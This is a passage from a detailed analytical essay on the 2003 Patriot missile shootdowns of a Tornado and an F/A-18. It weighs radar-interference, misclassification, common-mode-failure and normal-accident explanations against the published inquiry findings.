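where Δt is how much later B sends its pulse than A, and ΔR is how much farther B is from the jet than A is. Postol uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. With both radars equally far from the jet, this gives 300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2, or 15 km. A jet 20 km from radar A and 10 km high would then have a ghost 35 km from the radar and 17.5 km high, well above the height at which a fighter normally flies.

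To look like a ballistic missile, the ghost has to move fast as well as appear high. A fixed delay cannot make it approach the radar faster than the jet's own speed. It could move sideways faster than the jet, but only 1.75 times as fast in this example.

A changing delay can make the ghost appear to move as fast as a missile. If Δt shrinks by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost approaches the radar at 300,000 km/s × 0.00001 ÷ 2, or 1.5 km/s, ignoring the jet's own movement. On the line of sight in the example, it would also descend about 0.75 km each second. Riggs gives the speed of Iraqi missiles as up to three times the speed of sound, or about 1 km/s. The ghost would match that speed if Δt shrank by just under 7 microseconds per second.

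Postol's slides give the delay but no figure for drift, so the drift must be justified separately. A clock that drifted by 10 microseconds per second would gain or lose nearly a second a day, and a military radar's clock should be much steadier than that. The drift would more plausibly come from two radars repeating their pulses at slightly different intervals, and it would have to stay regular long enough for the computer to form a track.

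Batteries in Iraq were close enough for their beams to overlap. Postol assumed that Patriot radars searched no lower than three degrees above the horizon. If so, a jet at 30,000 feet would be in view from about 150 km away and one at 15,000 feet from about 80 km, so batteries a few tens of kilometres apart would search much of the same sky. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close to one another and to other radars.

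There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. It requires radar A to accept a pulse from radar B as its own, which designers can make less likely by varying the frequency or coding of the pulses. The echo's frequency would also depend on the jet's real speed, which would not match the ghost's apparent speed. Whether Patriot's software compared the two is not public. Postol did not have the track data, so "informed guess" is a fair description of the hypothesis.

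### Which error fits the evidence

| Account | What the display showed | Cause of the error | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command | The jet, labelled as a missile | Not given | How a jet passed for a much faster missile |
| Hawley | A false track | Radar interference | Why two batteries and the command post agreed |
| Postol | A false track that a real aircraft had produced | Echoes of another radar's pulses | Why the batteries agreed, and how the launch came about |
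| Riggs | The jet, labelled as a missile | Not given | Why this track looked more convincing than earlier ones |

The target's apparent speed suggests that the track was false. Postol's slides put the jet at 85 percent of the speed of sound, less than a third of the speed of the missiles Riggs describes. Software that followed the jet accurately seems unlikely to have classified it as a ballistic missile, but a ghost with a drifting delay could have appeared to move at a missile's speed.

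The agreement between batteries is evidence against interference between their radars. In Postol's two-radar example, the radars have opposite errors. If B's pulse reaches A late and creates a ghost 15 km beyond the jet, A's pulse reaches B early and creates one 15 km in front of it. A's ghost approaches quickly while B's moves away, so the two radars would not see the same incoming missile. A third radar might change this, or one battery's false track might have reached the others over the data link and looked like a separate detection. But according to Central Command's summary, the second battery itself detected the aircraft, and a real object is the simplest reason for two radars to see something in the same place.

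Alpha Battery's experience also suggests that the missile track came from a real aircraft. Its display had followed the other F/A-18 as an unknown target before the symbol changed to a missile, so the software apparently relabelled an existing track. The officers who examined the flight data did not fire. They may have seen that the target was moving at an aircraft's speed, but Riggs does not say what they found. The next day Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and Riggs's sources believed that these were also friendly aircraft. Echo had lost contact with the command post and, by their account, had authority to shoot, but its officers held their fire because they no longer trusted the system.

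The two errors together would explain more than either alone. In MIT Technology Review's account of Postol's hypothesis, the system creates false targets and then correlates them with real aircraft nearby. The display would show a real jet's track with a false missile's label, and both Hawley and Central Command would be partly right. The U.S. Army's December 2004 statement listed software improvements to the "identification, classification and correlation" of objects, which would be a sensible response to such a fault. But the statement did not mention false tracks, and no investigator has publicly described the shootdown this way.

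It is also unclear why the system classified the Navy jets as unknown rather than friendly. An Army lessons-learned briefing that Government Executive reported in July 2003 suggests that having many radars in the area could cause this, because earlier tests had shown that queries from too many systems could jam aircraft transponders. Nobody has reported that this happened to White's transponder.

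Patriot had fired at a false track, but its interceptors hit White's F/A-18. They were PAC-3s, which use their own seekers late in flight. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and picked up the F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which draws on correspondence with Hawley, treats the reason as still unknown. Postol told MIT Technology Review that an interceptor should search only a limited area, and that the missiles had made large course corrections to reach the jets. He thought this indicated a separate fault in their homing.

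Postol's geometry may help explain how an interceptor fired at a false track could hit a real jet. The ghost lies on the line of sight from the radar to the jet that produced it. If it appears to be coming straight at the battery, as the track did on Echo's display, it has to pass through the jet's position on the way. With the numbers used above, a ghost that starts 15 km beyond the jet and closes at 1.5 km/s gets there in ten seconds. An interceptor sent to meet it at about that time would arrive close to the jet, and its seeker would not have to search far to find it. A false track could therefore lead to a real hit without a second malfunction, though this does not prove that interference caused the shootdown. If the track was the jet itself, mislabelled as a missile, the hit would need no such explanation.

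Recorded radar data might have settled the matter. An Army general said in Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003) that the Army fitted Patriot with recorders after 1991, when poor data had fed the dispute over the system's success rate. Officials conceded that not all the recorders were running during the nine intercepts of Iraqi missiles. According to Riggs, none of them worked in the battalion that shot down White. Soldiers had complained that the recorders often broke down and that spares were scarce.

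### The question of discipline

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director, according to Hawley. The board found that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after the missiles were in the air. Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", as its spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, told The Washington Post.

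These statements do not contradict each other, since a board can recommend a reprimand that nobody issues. The recommendation may have been dropped after General Abizaid reviewed the findings, though Frushour said she did not know the outcome. Alternatively, the director may have been reprimanded, but Central Command might not have counted this as discipline because a reprimand in the US Army is usually an administrative measure. Hawley does not say whether anyone acted on the recommendation.

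The two official bodies also criticised different acts. In its summary, Central Command faulted how the battery reached launch status, before the missiles fired. The Army board, by Hawley's account, faulted the director for not stopping the missiles after launch. If White's father was right about the timing, a director who had not meant to fire would have had less than ten seconds to notice the launch, realise that the target might be false, and order an abort.

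Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His criticism is persuasive about the last few seconds. It is weaker about the order itself, since an officer who controls launchers should know which firing mode they are in. However, the Army shared responsibility for a procedure in which forgetting the mode could cause a launch.

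Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, told the Post that he did not blame the soldiers. Earlier that year, he had complained to Riggs that the Army had not warned Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

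## Could any battery have made the same error?

Two Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft within eleven days. By Riggs's account, the one that hit the Tornado was Charley Battery, under the Army's 11th Brigade. Echo Battery hit the F/A-18. Before the invasion, Colonel Heidi Brown, who commanded the 31st Air Defense Artillery Brigade, had called Echo "a great battery" and said everyone wanted it to cover their ground. The crew that fired on the Tornado had met the Army's training standard. A single badly run unit therefore cannot explain both losses, but that does not show that the other 58 or so batteries would have made the same error.

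### Shared causes, coincidences and chain reactions

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several seemingly separate units fail. Scharre's example, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and its backup diesel generators started as planned. The tsunami that followed, more than 40 feet high, came over the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. One wave could disable all 12 because they stood on low ground.

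Generators can also fail together by coincidence, if two develop unrelated faults in the same week. Or one failure can cause another, as when a generator stops and the extra load burns out the one next to it. Adding generators protects against coincidence, and isolating them keeps one failure from causing another. Neither measure would have helped at Fukushima, where the plant needed some of its generators on higher ground.

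A shared flaw can make units fail at different times. The wave reached all the generators together, but a software flaw copied into 60 batteries can stay harmless in each one until an aircraft happens to trigger it. The failures then come days apart and look unrelated, so it is hard to tell from the shootdowns alone whether they had a shared cause.

### What the batteries had in common

| Feature | Same in every battery? | Basis |
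|---|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably, in US batteries | The British board called them generic |
| Firing doctrine and training | Largely, in US batteries | British and American inquiries both criticised them |
| Mode 4 IFF | Yes, and it worked poorly | Defense Science Board |
| Software version | Unknown | No public list by battery |
| Links to headquarters | No | The Tornado battery lacked equipment that its neighbour had |
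| Mode 1 codes | Unknown | Known to be missing only in the Tornado battery |
| Position and nearby radars | No | Batteries stood in several countries and some moved with the invasion |
| Firing mode and launcher status | No | Some units put launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost |

Even the orders on when to fire may have differed between batteries. According to The Cove, the battery that shot down the Tornado was under "Weapons Tight", but Riggs reported that the Patriots he was with were on "weapons free", which he took to mean that a battalion could launch without higher approval. UPI defined the same term more loosely, as permission to fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Either the orders varied between units or one of the reports is wrong. Whatever the orders, batteries could fire in self-defence.

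Communications were worst in the Tornado battery, which was unusual in having to wait for its radios, but they were poor elsewhere too. Other batteries also commonly lacked a good picture of the surrounding airspace. The U.S. Army's September 2003 information paper calls long-range communications equipment "a major shortfall in current Patriot Brigades". It also says that nobody had emphasised connecting Patriot to the joint data network in Kuwait, and that units worked out how to combine their defences with those of other battalions "on the fly".

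Much less is known about the allied batteries, which made up 22 of the 62 in the Defense Science Board's larger count. The criticism of doctrine and training concerned the US Army, and allied crews may have trained differently. No allied battery shot down a friendly aircraft, but this is weak evidence either way, because if all 62 batteries had been equally likely to make the mistake, there was still about a 42 percent chance that both shootdowns would come from the 40 American ones.

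### What the investigators concluded

None of the published summaries states that any battery could have made the same error. The Ministry of Defence summary comes closest in its details. Three of the eight contributory factors it lists would also have applied to other American batteries: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, and the firing doctrine and training. Two were specific to this battery, namely its isolation and its missing Mode 1 codes. One was the fault in the aircraft. The other two, airspace planning and the instructions to aircrew, affected other coalition aircraft but not how a Patriot battery worked.

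The "unique circumstances" that Flight International quoted from the ministry are therefore mostly in the second half of that list.

US Central Command also treated the early incidents as isolated. After the F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, the command described that incident and the loss of the Tornado as "separate and distinct", according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, though it was considering changes to procedures. A British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, told his crews that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", UPI reported. Echo Battery shot down the F/A-18 soon afterwards.

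Central Command later found, however, that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures, the American Forces Press Service reported. This suggests that other batteries could have made the same error. If the crew did nothing unusual, the cause lay outside the crew, and every other American battery operated under many of the same conditions. The F/A-18 finding offers less support, because Central Command found that somebody had violated the procedures for reaching launch status, NBC News reported.

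Hawley came closest to finding that any battery could have made the same error, calling the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen" in 2017. According to an earlier article in Armed Forces Journal, the most surprising thing about the Army Research Laboratory's assessment was that "there really were no surprises". Both judgments concern the Army's air defence branch as a whole. They mean that an accident was likely somewhere in the force, which is a weaker claim than that any battery could have had one.

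The "any battery" claim is therefore an inference from what the investigators found. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Every battery used the same classification rule.
2. A friendly aircraft on an ordinary flight could satisfy that rule.
3. The other safeguards were weak everywhere.
4. So any battery could have made the same error.

To say that any battery could have made the same error may mean only that no battery had a dependable defence against it, or it may mean that any crew shown the same track would have fired. Most of the evidence concerns the first, weaker claim.

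### Did every battery use the same rule?

The British board wrote that the criteria were programmed into "the Patriot computer", which suggests Patriot systems in general, and were based on missiles available worldwide. They are therefore unlikely to have been unique to one site in Kuwait.

Local settings could have made a difference. If McCarthy is right that a battalion could narrow the limits during a deployment, some batteries may have had tighter limits. Few probably did, since the Army's air defence school found that units knew very little about the tables that held such values.

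More seriously, the rule covers only one of the two shootdowns. Patriot displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the F/A-18's track may have been false. The second shootdown therefore did not repeat the first, and it cannot confirm that other batteries had the flaw that killed Main and Williams.

A deeper fault might still connect the two. Philip Coyle told the Arms Control Association in April 2003 that Patriot's radar was "excellent" and should be able to tell an aircraft from a missile, but that it was less clear whether the software used the radar's information properly. Every battery running the same software would share a fault of that kind. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org suspected several faults, telling Riggs that the trouble was not a single ghost in the machine but "a haunted house". MIT Technology Review reported Theodore Postol's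 theory that neighbouring batteries interfered with each other. In that case, the danger would depend on where a battery stood, and one with no other Patriot radar nearby could have run the same software without having this problem.

### Could an ordinary flight satisfy it?

Another battery could have made the same error, because the Tornado was flying the published speed and height procedure for its airfield. But the error also required the aircraft to be flying towards the radar with its transponder not responding.

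This last condition made some batteries much more exposed to the error than others. A battery near the approach to a busy air base would see descending jets pointed at it every night. One in the desert south of Najaf would mostly see aircraft crossing at high altitude. Both computers ran the same rule, but far fewer flights would have satisfied it at the desert site.

### Were the other safeguards weak everywhere?

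IFF is the clearest case of a force-wide problem. The Defense Science Board criticised Mode 4 across the whole force, not only in the Tornado. Dennis White, the F/A-18 pilot's father, told UPI that his son was flying with his squadron commander, whose aircraft also had IFF, so either both jets had failed to identify themselves or the Army had failed to identify them.

A shared cause is more likely than two separate breakdowns. If one transponder in 20 fails, the invented rate used earlier, two unrelated failures would occur in about one in 400 pairs of aircraft. A fault in the Patriot equipment, or interference that drowned out the replies, would have affected both jets. So would a wrong code loaded on the carrier, though the Navy generally required a successful Mode 4 check before each launch. It is not clear from the public findings which of these happened.

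The record on crews is longer. Hawley's 2007 report states that Patriot's developers assumed operators would make up for its known weakness in classifying tracks, and that nobody had checked this assumption in testing. Exercises had given reasons to doubt it:

- In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, with IFF and radio jammed, Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly jets that strayed into their zones 50 percent of the time. With IFF restored, the figure fell to 6 percent. UPI took these numbers from Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major who had studied Patriot's friendly-fire history for a master's thesis.
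- In August 1993 a test of Patriot and other air defences, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, produced what the National Research Council called "unacceptably high levels of (simulated) fratricide".
- In March 2000 Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation, a military spokesperson told the Arms Control Association.
- In April 2002 there were more simulated engagements of friendly forces, according to the same spokesperson.

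The crews in these earlier exercises were different from those of 2003, so the tendency to shoot at friendly aircraft did not begin with Charley or Echo Battery. According to Hawley, similar simulated shootdowns occurred in a test of revised software after the 2003 shootdowns.

But most of this evidence concerns a somewhat different mistake. In Green Flag, Patriot was defending against aircraft, and a crew could shoot at a jet because it was in the wrong place and had not identified itself. In Iraq, the crews were not assigned to defend against aircraft, and they fired because they believed they saw missiles. The short descriptions of the 2000 and 2002 exercises do not specify what Patriot mistook the friendly aircraft for. The exercises are good evidence that friendly aircraft were poorly protected in general, but only indirect evidence that other crews would have mistaken one for a missile.

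The Army also had evidence that waiting before firing would reduce fratricide. In simulations presented at a 1995 workshop, waiting 60 seconds after acquiring a target cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86 percent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. Friendly aircraft in the test strayed from their expected paths for between 30 and 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90, so crews could tell them apart by how long they strayed. The training to engage early discouraged crews in every American battery from waiting. However, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was a missile, and a 60-second wait would have used up about all the time they had.

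Some crews held their fire, so the evidence does not establish that every battery would have made the same error. Alpha Battery did not fire on the second F/A-18, and Echo did not fire on its 15 missile tracks the next day. Alpha had more time, and Echo had learned to distrust the system. Both crews saw ballistic missile symbols, whereas the Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile. No public source describes another crew that saw that symbol and waited, so there is no comparison for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

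There is good evidence that any American battery could have made the same error. The batteries probably shared the rule and certainly shared the unreliable IFF, and their crews had learned the same habits. But the evidence does not show that every battery was equally likely to shoot, because that depended on where it stood, how well it was connected and how long its crew had to examine a target.

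### Why a second battery's agreement adds little

The Washington Post reported that the operators who mistook the F/A-18 for a missile grew more confident because two batteries and the command post agreed. Agreement is a sensible reason for confidence if the batteries make mistakes independently, but not if they share a flaw.

Reliability engineers often use a number called the beta factor, the fraction of a unit's errors that come from a cause it shares with other units. Suppose each battery wrongly shows a friendly aircraft as a missile in 1 case in 1,000. If the errors are independent, two batteries will both be wrong about the same aircraft in one case in a million.

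Now suppose that 10 percent of the errors are shared. Both batteries then make a shared error in 0.1 × 1/1,000 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. The remaining errors are independent, with a rate of 0.9 in 1,000 for each battery, and they coincide in fewer than one case in a million, so the total is still about 1 in 10,000. This is about 100 times the rate of double errors if all errors were independent.

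The effect on what an operator should believe is just as large. This assumes the starting odds worked out earlier for the whole war, 9 missiles to 41,000 friendly flights, and a battery that always shows a real missile as a missile.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Both batteries wrong about a friendly aircraft | Odds of missile to friend after one battery's report | Odds after both agree |
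|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1:4.6 | 220:1 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1:4.6 | 20:1 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1:4.6 | 2.2:1 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1:4.6 | 1:2.3 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1:4.6 | 1:4.6 |

An operator who assumes the batteries make errors independently will be almost certain that a track is a missile once a second battery reports it. But if the batteries share a tenth of their errors, there is still nearly a one in three chance that the track is a friendly aircraft. If they share half, it is more likely to be friendly than hostile, even after both reports.

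The error rate and the shares are invented, and the real values for Patriot are not public. But there are reasons to think the shared fraction at Karbala was high. Both batteries were looking at the same piece of sky, probably with similar software, and their crews had learned to trust that software. The command post added even less independent confirmation, because it had the first battery's report before it designated the track as a missile. To that extent, the first battery passed its mistake on to the command post.

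A better check would have used a source that could not fail in the same way. One was the early-warning aircraft that was reporting the two Navy jets as friendly. Another was a satellite that could detect the heat of a launch, a method Space Command had used earlier in the war to confirm that a Patriot track was spurious. Even the speed reading under the "track amplification data" tab would have tested the missile symbol against something other than more missile symbols.

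Several checks inside one battery can share a weakness. Scharre writes that three "separate, independent systems" failed in the Tornado shootdown: the automated classification, the IFF and the human operator. One dead transponder was enough to weaken all three, so they were hardly independent.

### Millions of chances to be wrong

The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. With so many chances, even a very unlikely failure could kill someone, so the scale of the war could largely explain the shootdowns.

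Multiplying 41,000 coalition flights by 60 batteries gives 2.46 million pairings of a flight with a battery. If each pairing had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be about 2.5, and the chance of having none would be only 9 percent. A failure rate that seems very low in testing can therefore be too high for a war with this many flights and batteries.

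The two actual shootdowns correspond to one in 1.23 million pairings. This figure is very rough, because with only two events the 95 percent confidence range runs from about one in 10 million to one in 340,000. The count also includes many impossible pairings, since a radar in Kuwait could not see a jet over northern Iraq. If each flight passed within view of six batteries on average instead of 60, the rate would be ten times as high, at one in 123,000.

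The risk also varied widely between encounters, which an average doesn't show. A jet with a working transponder that crossed well to one side of a battery was at almost no risk. Nearly all the danger must have come from the few encounters in which the IFF failed and the jet flew roughly toward the battery. In those encounters, the chance of a shootdown was far higher than one in a million.

The exposure argument explains why at least one battery was likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it does not show that any particular battery was likely to do so. Scharre compares such events to a lottery, in which each ticket has a tiny chance of winning but somebody wins. If the expected number of shootdowns was two and all 60 batteries were equally exposed, each had about a 3 percent chance of causing one during the month.

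The argument does not show that the batteries shared a flaw, either. With so many opportunities, rare and unrelated failures could also have produced two shootdowns, so the case for a shared cause has to rest on what the inquiries found about criteria, training and IFF.

### Two in 11 or three in 12

Published accounts give Patriot several different fratricide rates for the same war.

| Count | Errors | Opportunities | Rate |
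|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | 2 shootdowns | 11 engagements by US units | 18% |
| *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* | 3 attacks on friendly targets | 12 uses of Patriot | 25% |
| Shootdowns per flight | 2 shootdowns | 41,000 sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Defense Science Board's figures | 2 shootdowns | Up to 2.46 million pairings | 1 in 1.23 million |

*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short Military.com item about the *60 Minutes* report, gives the figure "three of the 12 times", which almost certainly includes the F-16 incident. The Arms Control Association counted nine missiles destroyed, two aircraft shot down and a third aircraft targeted, for a total of 12. But the battery never launched at the F-16, so Hawley's two in 11 is the better figure for engagements.

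The count of 11 may be too low, however. If the air battle log is accurate, there was also an automatic launch at a spurious track. Adding it gives three in 12 again, by coincidence, but with a different third case. The Defense Science Board's task force also received a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", so somebody had numbered at least 15 volleys. Batteries may have fired more than one volley at some Iraqi missiles, and the list of briefings does not explain the numbering.

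Even if 11 is correct, the 18 percent figure depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. Had Patriot engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and still shot down the same two aircraft, the rate would have been about 2 percent, but friendly aircrews would have been no safer.

### Many identical weapons failing at once

Scharre sees a larger danger in shared flaws. When one person makes a mistake, the next may not repeat it, but a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every weapon of the same type. Commanders should therefore consider the damage all those weapons could do if they failed together. The worst outcome would be what Scharre calls "mass fratricide", with large numbers of weapons firing on their own side before anyone could stop them.

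Identical machines sometimes fail together. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line. Testing had missed a flaw that every aircraft shared, and all eight crossed the line within a short time.

The Patriot shootdowns had no trigger of that kind. They happened days apart, when two aircraft flew within view of two particular batteries, and the computer put each aircraft in a different category. The best evidence is that a person approved the shot at the Tornado, while the F/A-18 was shot down in an automatic engagement. Even if the same weakness caused both, it appeared in one battery at a time, so commanders had a chance to react in between, which a simultaneous failure would not have given them. They used that chance badly, putting the launchers on standby but leaving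 the batteries in automatic mode.

Echo Battery's display of 15 missiles at once is closer to what Scharre fears. According to UPI, a Patriot crew can fire two missiles at each target to make sure of a kill. At that rate, 15 tracks would have taken 30 missiles, and a battery with eight launchers of PAC-2s carries 32. If Echo had been in automatic mode with its launchers ready, it might have fired most of its missiles at friendly aircraft, though not all at once, because Patriot can guide only about nine missiles at a time in their final phase. Even so, only one battery would have made the error. The false tracks reported from Jordan and Kuwait show that the problem was widespread, but not that it struck many batteries in the same minute.

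Interference between radars is the most likely way for several batteries to have made the same error at once. If many batteries with overlapping beams can create false missiles on one another's displays, a single group of aircraft flying through the area could make them appear on several displays at the same time. Each battery in automatic mode with launchers ready might then fire without waiting for the others. This possibility follows from Postol's unproven theory, and no public account describes it happening.

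Scharre proposes human variety as a protection. He argues that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way", so requiring a person to approve each shot limits the damage. Echo's case supports this, because its officers refused to act on 15 tracks that the computer classified as missiles. The night before, though, operators at three sites had all accepted the same false missile. The Army had trained them alike, given them similar displays and taught them to react quickly, so they varied less than Scharre's argument assumes. Alpha's officers belonged to the same battalion but came to a different conclusion, apparently because they had time to look at the flight data.

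## Unavoidable accident or known defect

Patriot had been in service for nearly 20 years when its crews shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, which gave the Army and Raytheon plenty of time to look for weaknesses that the batteries shared. Some writers argue that a system as complicated and fast as Patriot will eventually kill friendly aircrew, however carefully people run it. Others argue that the Army had evidence of the faults behind the shootdowns and could have acted on it before the war.

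### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure that grows out of a system's own structure, even when competent people are running it. Such accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. With more slack, people can often notice an unexpected problem and recover from it.

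The textbook example, which Scharre retells in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours 20 minutes to discover the open one. Engineers could have prevented any one of these faults, but nobody could have listed every way small faults might combine.

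Perrow also saw a conflict in how people should control such systems. As the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, tight coupling requires central authority because small mishaps spread quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. Patriot crews faced a version of this conflict. The Army drilled them to react at once, as fast missiles require, but this training left them poorly prepared to question an unusual track.

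"Inevitable" here means in the long run. Scharre relies partly on the argument that enough encounters make even a very unlikely accident almost certain. But that argument applies equally to a known fault that nobody has repaired. Perrow's theory also requires that people could not reasonably have foreseen how the failures would combine.

### How well the shootdowns fit

Scharre compares Patriot with nuclear plants, airliners and spacecraft, and argues that both shootdowns had the features of a normal accident.

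| Premise | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Several failures combined | Silent transponder, broad missile criteria, missing data link, trusting crew | Missile track, order to ready the launchers, automatic mode |
| Nobody could have foreseen the combination | Doubtful | More plausible |
| Events moved too fast for people to understand them | Partly true, as the crew had about a minute | True once the missiles had launched |

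Nobody has measured Patriot's complexity. Ding's evidence for it includes the phrase "enormous complexity" from an April 2003 Los Angeles Times article, published long before the investigations ended. Better evidence comes from the airspace around the batteries. A 1996 National Research Council report found that pilots become more vulnerable to friendly fire each time one air controller hands them over to another. According to UPI, Nathan White wrote in his last e-mail that he would change controllers 12 times on the way to a target.

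The argument that the Tornado shootdown was unavoidable is weakest on foresight, because the coalition had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, so its planners had expected transponders to fail. Scharre himself wrote that the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust were preventable, and blamed inadequate design and training. The only failure he thought "may not have been preventable" was the computer's misidentification.

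The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better, partly because the theory predicts that safety measures can create new ways for accidents to happen. The launchers were put on standby as a precaution, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so an order to get the launchers ready caused them to fire.

Hawley also called the shootdowns normal accidents in his 2017 essay, but for a reason that does not depend on a surprising interaction. Automation could not yet deal reliably with unusual situations, so people had to step in at critical moments, and people who mostly watch a machine are bad at stepping in. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. He thinks specialists can predict very well what kinds of error such systems will produce, though not when or how often. On this view the shootdowns were foreseeable, and they were unavoidable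 only while the Army kept the same design, training and habits.

### Warnings before 2003

The earliest warnings Hawley describes came from the 1991 Gulf War. He mentions "a number of anecdotal reports" of close calls with friendly aircraft, caused by classification and identification problems in automatic mode, but gives no dates, units or total. The standing order to hold fire against aircraft may have kept some of these mistakes from becoming shootdowns. The order would also have made it easier for the Army to believe after the war that Patriot could tell friendly aircraft from missiles.

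In 1992 Hawley tried to persuade the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious about automatic mode. When this failed, he wrote *The Human Side of Automation*, which summarised research on people and automated systems and applied it to air defence. Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A warrant officer on the investigating team then told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American name for the invasion).

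That is striking praise from someone who had seen the inquiry's evidence, but Hawley is the only public source for it. The 1992 version remains unpublished, and the version he published with two colleagues in 2005 came out after the shootdowns, so readers cannot use it to check what he had predicted. He could have predicted from a review of research on automation that crews would trust a wrong symbol, but he is less likely to have predicted that the software would mistake a descending jet for an anti-radiation missile.

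The most specific warning was about the error behind the Tornado shootdown, in which Patriot mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Ding quotes Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* as stating that this risk "had been identified during operational testing but had not been corrected", and that operators' training did not cover it. If this is right, the shootdown was foreseeable. The claim appears to come from Hawley's 2007 report, its earliest known public source.

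| Source | Claim about the tests |
|---|---|
| Hawley, 2007 | Operational tests showed that Patriot misclassified tracks; upgrades did not fully address this, and training left it out |
| Scharre, 2016 | The Tornado's misidentification may not have been preventable |
| Scharre, 2018 | Tests had identified the risk of taking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles |
| Ding, 2024 | Quotes Scharre's 2018 claim |

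The claim became more specific over time. In 2007, Hawley wrote about misclassified tracks in general. In the next paragraph, he added that users went on believing Patriot would not confuse aircraft with anti-radiation or ballistic missiles, which implies that the tests had shown such confusion but doesn't say which kind. He did not name the tests or say how often the errors occurred. Scharre may have learned more between 2016 and 2018, perhaps from Hawley, who had commented on the 2016 report. But on the public evidence, the three authors count as a single source, Hawley, who was well placed to know because he had read classified findings.

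In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, was still asking the Army to fly a test against an anti-radiation missile target to check its models and simulations, which raises further doubt about how much the earlier tests could have shown. Without such a flight, testers could still have seen Patriot mislabel an aircraft, but they would have known less about how well it recognised the real missiles, and so about how far they could safely tighten the criteria.

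Before the war, a Defense Science Board task force found "no crisis" in combat identification that called for "extraordinary action", though it recommended spending another $25 million a year on testing. Even after White's death, a Pentagon official who knew the Patriot programme told UPI that a ballistic warhead "looks entirely different than a fighter jet" and that there were "all kinds of safeguards".

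The Army had therefore probably received evidence that Patriot misclassified tracks, and it certainly knew from exercises that IFF was unreliable. It is less certain whether anyone had shown the Army the particular error that killed Main and Williams.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful than Perrow. They study groups that run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic controllers, nuclear submarine crews and the flight-deck crews of aircraft carriers. People in these groups look for small errors before they grow, defer to whoever knows most about a problem regardless of rank, and learn from near misses. Authority can move between headquarters and the front line as the situation changes, which is these researchers' answer to the conflict Perrow described.

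Hawley judged in 2017 that Patriot units "did not, and still do not" meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation, citing inexperienced crews, rote drills and the habit of trusting the system without question. Some of the evidence for this view comes from other sources. The Army's internal report found that nobody had told the units in Kuwait about the false tracks in Jordan. A high-reliability organisation would have treated those tracks as an urgent warning. In 2014, DOT&E found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. There was no money to fix this, and managers had accepted the resulting risk to the test assessment.

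It is unclear whether a Patriot unit could become a high-reliability organisation. A carrier's crew launches and lands real aircraft every day and soon discovers its mistakes, while a Patriot crew may go years without firing at a real target. Ding points out that many studies of high-reliability organisations looked at work outside combat, where other goals did not compete with safety. In Kuwait, a crew that held its fire for too long might have let a missile through. Hawley adds that constant wariness is hard to keep up, and that several of the admired organisations had to build subcultures at odds with their own services.

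Still, Alpha Battery's officers acted much as the theory recommends when they checked the flight data and held their fire, and Echo's officers held theirs the next day. Officers could therefore be wary with the existing equipment, but Echo's seem to have become so only after a fatal mistake.

### Ding's case against the acquisition process

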